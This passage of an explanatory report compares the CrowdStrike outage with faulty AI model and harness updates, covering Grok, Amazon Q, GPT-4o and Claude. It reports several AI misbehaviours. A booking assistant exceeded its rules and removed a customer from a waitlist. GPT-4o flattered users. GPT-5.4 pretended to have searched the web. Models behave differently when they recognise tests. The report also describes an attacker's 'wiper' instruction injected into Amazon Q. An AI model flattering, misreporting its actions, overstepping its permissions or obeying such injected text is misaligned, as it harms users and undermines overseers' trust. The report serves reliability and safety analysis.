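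Pinning an older version can also help more than the CrowdStrike parallel suggests, even when something other than a version update introduces the fault. The CrowdStrike crash did not affect sensors older than version 7.11, and the image bug of September 2026 affected two new OpenAI models but not earlier ones. Pinning gives little protection against a fault in a part that every model shares, such as the router.

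A few customers can avoid almost all of these changes by running an open-weight model on their own machines, where they decide when each part changes. The hosting company Replicate gives customers some of this control by labeling each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so they can keep requesting exactly that version. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that providers could offer firmer guarantees. However, Replicate is a host, and a business that wants the strongest closed models has to accept their owners' terms.

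### Grok's changes in May and July 2025

Two failures at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how quickly a change to instructions can take effect. Both involved Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the bot that writes Grok's replies. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's explanation that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

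xAI did not say how long the change was live. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours, and that someone then deleted many of them. xAI admitted that whoever made the change had got around its code review for prompts, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised stricter checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts.

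The second failure came less than eight weeks later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok account on X, and the update brought back old instructions. These encouraged Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and to be unafraid of offending people. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's account in detail. The company noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and then tested the instructions to find the lines responsible. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

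xAI blamed the system prompt and not the language model underneath, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. So the company had no need to retrain anything, and it could fix the fault by removing the old code. Even so, the bad version ran about 12 times as long as CrowdStrike's 78 minutes, although the results were offensive and public. The safeguards promised in May may have been aimed at the wrong place. They concerned employees who edit the prompt, whereas the July instructions came in through a code update.

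Neither case shows a fault spreading to thousands of dependent businesses. xAI's statements describe the reply bot on X and give no number of people affected. The local news station KION reported that in July, users could still talk to Grok in its private tab after xAI froze the public account. The faults were easy to spot because anybody on X could see the bad replies.

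## What access the security software had and what AI agents have

CrowdStrike's sensor runs in the Windows kernel, whereas an AI agent normally runs as an ordinary application. Even so, some agents can move a company's money or delete its database. Comparing the two requires separating what stops working when a program fails from what the program is allowed to do while it runs.

### Why a driver can stop the whole machine

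A Windows computer runs programs in either user mode or kernel mode. Applications such as browsers run in user mode. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that each of these applications has its own private range of memory addresses. One application can't alter another's data or reach the memory that Windows reserves for itself. If a browser crashes, the user can reopen it, and the rest of the computer keeps running.

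The core of Windows runs in kernel mode, along with many drivers, which are programs that extend what Windows can do. Everything in kernel mode shares one range of memory addresses. A driver there that writes to the wrong address can damage data belonging to Windows or to another driver, and if a driver there crashes, the whole operating system crashes.

CrowdStrike's driver read from a wrong address but wrote nothing. Windows still stopped the machine because it had no separate process to close and, according to a standard warning in the crash report CrowdStrike published, a program's own error handling cannot catch this kind of fault.

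Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), published eight days after the outage, explains why security companies accept this risk. A kernel driver can detect events anywhere on the machine, such as a program starting or a file changing, and block them. It may process heavy network traffic faster. It is also hard to disable, even for an attacker with administrator rights, and it can load early in startup, before malware that also tries to load early. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* defends kernel access as common practice in the industry, and Microsoft's own security products use it too.

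Early loading made the July 2024 fault worse because the driver started again with every reboot. Microsoft's certification tests could not cover the faulty file, because CrowdStrike puts each new Windows sensor through them with the content files current on that day, and it wrote the faulty file months later.

Microsoft thinks security products could do less in the kernel. A small driver would collect data and enforce blocks, and the rest of the product would handle updates and interpret content in user mode, where it can recover from a crash. The July fault was in the part of the sensor that interpreted content, so with this design it would probably have crashed only one process.

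On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released a Windows platform that lets security products watch and block activity from user mode. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, CrowdStrike plans to support it in early 2027. But CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection, so Falcon will apparently stay in the kernel.

A failure in a hosted AI model can't crash a customer's computer in this way, because the customer receives only the model's output. If the service goes down, the manufacturer's invoice agent gets an error, and the manufacturer's other software keeps running unless it was waiting for the agent.

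### Where an agent's power comes from

A model produces text, and the harness carries out actions such as paying an invoice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

The manufacturer therefore decided what its invoice agent could do when it set the agent up. It gave the agent credentials, the passwords or digital keys that the accounting system and the bank accept as proof of identity. It provided tools for searching purchase orders and scheduling payments, but not for other tasks, such as adding a new supplier. It also let the agent make payments of up to $10,000 without asking for approval.

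The model provider holds none of the agent's permissions, and a model update doesn't add any, but it does change how the agent uses the ones it has. If an update makes the model read order numbers as payment amounts, the bank receives a properly signed payment request from an authorised customer for the wrong sum, and has no obvious reason to refuse it.

The manufacturer's $10,000 rule is written in the agent's instructions, so it works only while the model follows it, and a bad update could make the model worse at following instructions. If the manufacturer built the same rule into the harness, or asked the bank to reject larger payments, it would hold whatever the model produced.

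The line between provider and customer is less clear when one company supplies both the model and the harness. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, makes a coding assistant called Amazon Q Developer. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes commands for finding and displaying files that the assistant could run without a person's confirmation, which was a problem if one of those files was malicious. Whoever writes the harness decides which commands need confirmation and can change the list in an update. The customer's credentials would stay the same, but people might check less of what the agent did with them.

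Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, also found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), government guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published with international partners, lists privileges first among the security risks. It advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges. A bad update would do far less harm if most businesses followed this advice, but there don't seem to be public figures on how many do.

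An AI agent with modest permissions can still harm someone. In August 2026 ASD drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes for a user. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Nothing had crashed and no bad update was reported, so the case illustrates only the kind of harm an agent can do while it is working.

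### Three dependents of one model

Suppose three businesses use the same model and the provider makes a bad change to it. A shop has a chatbot that answers customers' questions and has no tools. A software company has a coding agent that can merge changes into the company's main code and deploy them to the live service. The manufacturer has its payments agent.

| Dependent | What it can do | Worst result of a crash | Worst result of a wrong action |
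|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only answers | Produce text for a person to read | Somebody gets no answer when they urgently need one | Somebody acts on bad advice and comes to serious harm |
| Coding agent that can merge and deploy | Change software that customers are using | Work stops, perhaps with a deployment half finished and the service down | The agent deletes the live database |
| Payments agent | Send money from the company's account | Bills go unpaid until staff take over | Money goes to the wrong accounts and the company can't get it back |

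When an AI agent crashes, the results are fairly mild, more like an ordinary cloud outage than like July 2024. CrowdStrike's crash did so much damage because it stopped the computers that airlines and hospitals used to run everything else. If a payments agent stops, the accounts department still has its computers and can pay urgent bills by hand, provided someone there still knows how.

Wrong actions are harder to compare, so a measure helps. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses "reach", the most harm of a particular kind that an agent's permissions would allow it to do. For a payments agent, this depends on how much money it can send. A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. An agent that handles 40 invoices a day and can pay up to $10,000 on each could send $400,000 a day. A daily limit of $50,000 at the bank would cut its reach by seven eighths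 without changing the model.

A chatbot has reach if people act on its answers without checking them. One of Nagaraj and Lee's examples is a group of AI assistants that help hospital staff decide how urgently patients need care. The assistants' reach is the number of patients whose treatment they influence in a shift, and the harm becomes irreversible once somebody acts on a bad recommendation. A chatbot that gives medical advice could therefore do more harm than a coding agent that can change only a test copy of the software.

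CrowdStrike's sensor also had the authority to block programs and stop files from being written to disk. A different bad update might have caused it to block harmless programs on millions of working machines. CrowdStrike now lists a surge in false alarms, along with crashes, among the failures that a staged release should catch. That failure would have been a much closer precedent for an agent taking a wrong action. The actual outage is good evidence of what happens when software with deep access stops a machine, but weak evidence of what happens when software with broad authority keeps running and makes wrong decisions.

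### Taking away the permission to destroy

Nagaraj and Lee, two US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, also consider coding agents. They imagine a large group of agents that share one model and one set of tools for testing and releasing code. Each agent can read, change, merge and deploy code. A model update then makes every agent's judgement worse at the same time.

An agent's reach in this example is the number of services that its deployment permissions cover. A company can read this from its own configuration before anything has gone wrong, so it doesn't need a history of accidents. An outage counts as reversible. Deleting a live data store, overwriting the history of the code or changing credentials so that nobody can recover them counts as irreversible. For irreversible actions, the model makes these assumptions:

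- A bad update, or another shock that the agents share, happens with probability $p$. A fraction $g$ of the agents is exposed to it.
- An exposed agent takes the destructive action with probability $\phi$ during the shock. At other times it does so with a lower background probability, $\phi_0$, which always applies to the agents that are not exposed.
- Prevention of strength $c$, between 0 and 1, removes that fraction of the extra risk, $\phi - \phi_0$.
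- Monitoring and review happen after the action, so they don't change how often it occurs.

Nagaraj and Lee then calculate the average harm per agent in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. As the number of agents grows, this approaches

$$F = \theta\phi_0 + \theta\, g\,(\phi-\phi_0)(1-c)\,\frac{p}{1-\tau}$$

where $\theta$ is the harm from one destructive action and $1-\tau$ is the fraction of cases that count as the worst. The first term is the background harm, and the second is what the shock adds. The last fraction, $p/(1-\tau)$, is the share of the worst cases in which the shock has happened. The formula holds only if the shock is rare enough for this share to be no more than 100%.

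In one illustration, the shock has a 3% chance of happening, every agent is exposed, and the probability of a destructive action rises from 1% to 50%. With $\theta$ set to 1, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases is about 0.30. By the same formula, exposing only half of the agents would reduce it to about 0.16, and full prevention would reduce it to 0.01. Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters to show how the model works and did not estimate them from data. They admit that the probability of a shared shock is especially hard to estimate, because there may have been only one such event, or none.

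Nagaraj and Lee conclude that, for the coding agents, only removing the destructive permission or limiting which agents hold it reduces the irreversible loss from a bad model update. Later review does nothing in their model, but only because the model assumes it comes too late. In the hospital example, they count compulsory human sign-off before the action as prevention, so the practical advice is to put the check before the deletion.

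The formula probably understates the benefit of removing a permission. It still includes the background risk even with full prevention, but an agent without permission to delete the database can't delete it on an ordinary day either. But the formula also leaves out what the company gives up. Some coding agents are useful mainly because they can deploy code without waiting for anyone.

Limiting which agents hold a permission also works less well if the agents can message one another. In an extended version of the model, one agent's message can lead another to treat a destructive action as authorised, so exposure spreads. If every two exposed agents expose one more on average, a small exposed fraction roughly doubles by the time the spread ends. Nagaraj and Lee therefore add a third measure, restricting which agents can contact which.

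Microsoft's advice to move work out of the kernel follows similar reasoning, since doing so limits the damage from undiscovered faults. AI customers can often take a single permission away from an agent and still get most of the benefit, for example by letting a coding agent deploy new versions but not delete data. In 2024 a business could not keep the CrowdStrike sensor without giving it kernel access.

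### The Amazon Q update of July 2025

In July 2025 AWS shipped an update to its coding assistant that contained an instruction from an attacker. The update was for the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a credential in the system that builds the extension had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

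The code contained an instruction for the assistant to destroy the user's files and cloud resources. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the release to 17 July and reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension. The number of people who received the instruction may be much smaller, because that total covers all versions since the extension first appeared. AWS's bulletin doesn't give a number for version 1.84.0.

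AWS's release process let the malicious code through, but AWS found that a syntax error had kept it from running and that it had not changed any customer's systems. The company replaced the credential, withdrew the version and released a clean one, 1.85.0. A person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that the code was defective on purpose, as a warning about AWS's security.

This attack shows how an update could misuse permissions that customers had granted for other reasons, although it is not an example of a bad model update because the model itself did not change. The attacker did not need the password to a cloud account if a developer had already given the assistant access to it. Running in user mode would not have helped much either, because although Windows keeps one application from altering another's memory, a program that runs under a developer's account can usually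 delete that developer's files.

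## Whether testing and staged release catch a behavioural fault

A crash is easy to catch before release. Suppose an update crashes half of the machines that install it, and the company first tries it on ten machines. The chance that at least one of them crashes is

$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999$$

or 99.9%. The testers don't need to know what might be wrong with the update, because a blue screen is obvious. This is why staged release was such a good remedy for CrowdStrike, whose other tests had missed the fault.

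A behavioural fault is harder to catch because the old version makes mistakes too. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent normally gets eight in ten invoices right, and a new version gets seven of its first ten right. The new version may be worse, or those ten invoices may have been unusually messy, so the tester has to run enough tasks to tell which.

### How many tasks a test needs

The usual formula for comparing two success rates is

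$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the old version's success rate, $p_2$ is the new version's and $n$ is the number of tasks that each version must attempt. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, two standard values listed in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the two versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, which statisticians call 80% power.

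Detecting a large difference takes very few tasks. Medical researchers in Uganda used this formula in *Characterization of the gut microbiome in Alzheimer disease and mild cognitive impairment* and needed only 12 people per group to detect a difference between 70% and 20%. The number needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. The table applies the formula to the manufacturer, assuming its agent handles 40 invoices a day.

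| Change after the update | Tasks needed for each version | Time for the manufacturer to run the new version on that many |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls from 80% to 40% | 20 | Half a day |
| Success falls from 80% to 70% | About 290 | A week |
| Success falls from 80% to 77% | About 2,900 | More than ten weeks |
| A rare error rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 | 16 years |

Anthropic eventually traced a performance drop of about three percentage points, such as a fall from 80% to 77%, to one line in Claude Code's system prompt that had passed weeks of internal tests. An increase of one error per 10,000 invoices may look too small to matter, but if a provider's customers process a million invoices a day between them, it means 100 extra mistakes a day.

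A large provider can collect 235,000 answers quickly, but it also has to judge them. Suppose an automatic grader flags an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, but also wrongly flags ten good answers in every 10,000. If the error becomes twice as common, the flags rise only from 11 to 12 in 10,000, and by the formula the provider then needs about 1.8 million answers from each version. A provider that checks 20 kinds of behaviour at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm at every launch, even when nothing has changed. A stricter threshold would prevent most false alarms but require even more answers.

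All of these calculations assume that the tester is counting the right thing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in internal tests and in a trial with real users, but it made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled people's anger. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

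OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explains that OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

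OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks.

1. Offline tests measured the model's performance in maths, coding and chat, and included some tests of personality. The results generally looked good.
2. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its published rules for the model discouraged it.
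3. Expert testers spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.
4. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version so that OpenAI could compare their ratings and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that OpenAI had A/B tested several candidate versions. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

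The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning about the fault before launch.

OpenAI decided to launch the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision. Simon Willison's 2025 post about OpenAI's account compares it to a good outage postmortem, although the fault was in the model's personality. Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' judgement.

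The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Users complained right away. One had jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI watched the feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. That was much slower than CrowdStrike's 78 minutes, although OpenAI had no customers' machines to repair afterwards.

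The rollback also depended on having a good version to go back to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The March version had presumably passed similar tests.

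### Why a larger trial would not have helped

The A/B test was in effect the first step of a staged release. OpenAI gave the update to a small group, saw that the measurements stayed good, and released it to everyone. Staging the release did not stop this update, though it would very probably have stopped CrowdStrike's bad file.

More users in the trial would not have changed the result, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance but can't correct a measure that goes up when the fault gets worse. Suppose 70% of the ratings for the old version are thumbs-up, and flattery raises this to 72%. By the formula above, about 8,100 ratings for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which the company would count as an improvement. With a million ratings for each version, the company would be almost certain to reach the same wrong conclusion.

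Experiments since then support this explanation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read an AI's answer about an imaginary dispute, and in the other they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. HH had also done better on user ratings and on how likely people were to return.

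*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Of these people, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

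In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to make several versions of one OpenAI model, then tested how often each answered correctly when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. A version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the ordinary model 59.6% and a strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But in separate studies, people discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

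The sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model, so extra flattery doesn't always win approval. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference. Relying on user ratings is still risky, because they did not reveal that one version gave in to almost any pressure.

A direct test of sycophancy would have been much more useful than a larger trial. The ordinary model in Naveed and Fain's study agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of questions, and the strongly sycophantic version agreed 89.5% of the time. By the formula above, about 75 questions would be enough to detect a difference that large. The change in GPT-4o was probably smaller than in this deliberately extreme example, but a direct test could still have been small. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according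 to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was working on its own when it released HH.

A fault can also raise scores other than user ratings. A provider might score its agents by how many jobs they finish without asking a person for help. If an update makes the invoice agent stop asking about invoices that don't match their orders, the agent's score will go up.

A slower rollout might have limited the damage, because public complaints were a better signal than the average rating. If OpenAI had spread the release over two weeks, some of the first users would probably have complained before most people had the update. That would have helped only if OpenAI had given the complaints more weight than the ratings, which it had just declined to do with concerns from its own testers.

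### What OpenAI changed

In response, OpenAI's policy since May 2025 has been to review behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality alongside safety, and to block a launch over them even when an A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give testers' judgement more weight. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model and comment before release.

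These changes address the actual mistake, because a tester's objection can now outweigh favourable metrics. The people at OpenAI who talked to HH did notice something wrong, which weakens the argument that AI providers cannot catch behavioural faults. But the changes depend on managers accepting a vague objection when the metrics look good and competitors are releasing new models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

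Faults also continued to get through testing. In early June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem, but this time automated monitoring after release detected it through a rise in content flags.

OpenAI has since developed a test closer to real use, which it describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and replaces the old model's answer with one written by the new model. AI graders count known kinds of bad behaviour in the new answers, and an automated audit searches for new kinds. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations to see how accurate its forecast was.

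Testing with replayed conversations also reduces the problem of models recognising tests and behaving differently in them. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, the model classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional tests.

The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), compares forecasts with outcomes for several GPT-5 models. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had previously caused trouble, predicted it in 7. The typical replay forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5.

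Replay did less well for GPT-5.4. Across all 20 behaviours, it was on average no better than assuming that each would be as common as in the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and pretends to have searched for something. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real service, which better engineering might remove.

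They divide the remaining difficulty into sample size and auditing. With about 700,000 answers, they expected to find any new misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of them. This calculation assumes that the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times or more. If the audit had counted flattery as politeness, as the A/B test in effect did, another million conversations would not have helped. The evidence that the audit works is thin, because it rests mainly on one fairly common fault, calculator hacking, which the audit found when OpenAI replayed an earlier release.

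Even a perfect audit can miss very rare faults. If a serious failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI therefore still uses tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

Businesses that build on the API have another reason for caution, because the ChatGPT forecasts left out API traffic, large business accounts and conversations with attached files. The manufacturer's invoice agent would not have been in the sample. OpenAI separately replayed 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. It used another model to imitate the tools, because an unreleased agent with access to the real ones could have caused the damage that OpenAI was trying to predict. A GPT-5.4 judge could barely tell the imitated sessions from real ones. Replay can therefore work for agents, but coding at OpenAI is not much like processing a manufacturer's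 invoices.

### What providers say about staged release in 2026

In April 2026, after Claude Code's quality had slipped, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt. It also said it would keep removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each line. For any change that might make the model less intelligent, it promised to roll the change out gradually, observe it for longer and test it more widely.

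The promise of gradual rollout covers only changes that somebody suspects might make the model worse. One of the faults that spring came from a change meant only to make it faster and cheaper for a user to return to an old session. A bug in the change repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The change got past human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated change to the display had hidden the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get, which would help with faults that nobody suspects.

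Wider tests may still miss a fault if the model can partly compensate for it. When three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse in 2025, Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Willison's post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final answer would count a recovery as a success, even if the model needed several extra attempts.

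OpenAI's release notes for 2026 describe some rollouts as gradual. In July, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ChatGPT customers but not to free users. In October, it announced GPT-6.1 Terra in *Versioonimärkmed*, the Estonian edition of the notes, for ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on the same day. These entries list which products and plans get a model, but not what result would make OpenAI stop the rollout. Starting with paying customers may have more to do with computing capacity than with caution. Such a rollout is a staged release in CrowdStrike's sense only if OpenAI would stop it when the measurements got worse.

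Changes to prompts and settings get even less explanation. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational, and its entry for the change doesn't mention a staged release. Earlier that month, it had shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's standard thinking time because users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally shortened thinking time on the "Extended" setting, which customers choose for more careful reasoning. OpenAI corrected this on 4 February.

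A provider that releases a change gradually also needs a fair comparison between the old and new versions. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain part of this, and people also use ChatGPT for different things from week to week. A provider that compares this week's results with last week's could therefore blame an update for the effects of a change in use, or miss a fault because a change in use hid it. It is safer to keep some similar users on the old version and compare the two groups over the same days.

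The manufacturer can keep 300 old invoices with known correct answers and test a new model on them before switching, which gives it a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. It can also count wrong payments instead of relying on how satisfied its staff are. But it can test a change beforehand only if it knows the change is coming, and providers usually give no warning when they alter the serving stack beneath a pinned snapshot.

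## How long a behavioural fault goes unnoticed after release

CrowdStrike withdrew its bad file after 78 minutes. Anthropic took between four days and about six weeks to remove each of six faults that made Claude worse in 2025 and 2026. In both years, customers complained before the company found the cause. Anthropic published dates for all six faults, so readers can trace each one from release to repair.

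### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. Some users complained within days, but *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

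By Anthropic's count, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

By then two more faults had started. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

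The third fault was in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. Before Claude produced each token, the software used a fast approximate method to pick out the most likely candidates. The compiler error sometimes made this method return the wrong candidates, so Claude chose from a worse list. This affected the Haiku 3.5 model and later turned out to affect Opus 3 as well.

Anthropic began to investigate in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persisted. It reversed the wrong setting on 2 September. On 4 September it corrected the routing and removed the compiler fault for Haiku 3.5. The fix for Opus 3 followed on 12 September. For customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, the routing fix arrived on 16 September (Google) and 18 September (Amazon), according to the developer news site FAUN.dev.

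Anthropic first publicly described two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1 at that point.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults

The misrouting was hard to detect from an average success rate. If the right servers completed 80% of tasks correctly and the wrong ones 50%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall success from 80% to 79.76%. By the usual formula for comparing two success rates, Anthropic would have needed about 440,000 tasks from before the fault began and as many from after to have a good chance of detecting that drop. With 16% of requests misrouted, about 1,200 tasks from each period would have been enough.

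Anyone who knew to compare the two kinds of server could have measured the fault with only about 36 tasks on each, but Anthropic was looking at Claude's answers as a whole.

The harm was also uneven. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the customer's next one was likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, so one programmer could have problems all week while a colleague noticed none.

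The three faults also produced different symptoms, on different hardware and at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause. The compiler fault was particularly confusing because a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether engineers had debugging tools on. A workaround from the previous December had hidden the underlying error until Anthropic changed the code around it.

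Anthropic did release changes to small groups first, but its checks on those groups missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy was another reason. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that its own rules limit when engineers may read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the bad answers they were trying to reproduce. A manufacturer that does not want strangers reading its invoices would probably welcome this rule, although it makes faults in the invoice agent harder to find.

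Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought Anthropic had a simpler problem, an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of software. Anthropic's published example of the compiler bug only printed its results for a person to read. Hearn's criticism fits the compiler bug well, since a small program can check whether a method for finding the most likely tokens finds them. Unit tests would not have helped much with the routing fault, because each server was doing what Anthropic had set it up to do.

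Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy, but six months later its tests missed another set of faults.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The faults of spring 2026 were in the harness around Claude, so the serving stack was working properly. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort. Anthropic told users about the change in a message in the program.

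Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, then restored the higher default on 7 April after more complaints. Anthropic took 34 days to accept that customers disliked the trade-off. This was a failure of judgement more than of detection, because the company knew what it had changed and roughly what the downside would be.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of recent conversations, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache expires and the system has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic meant to save users money at this point by deleting old reasoning once, but the bug deleted it again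 on every later turn.

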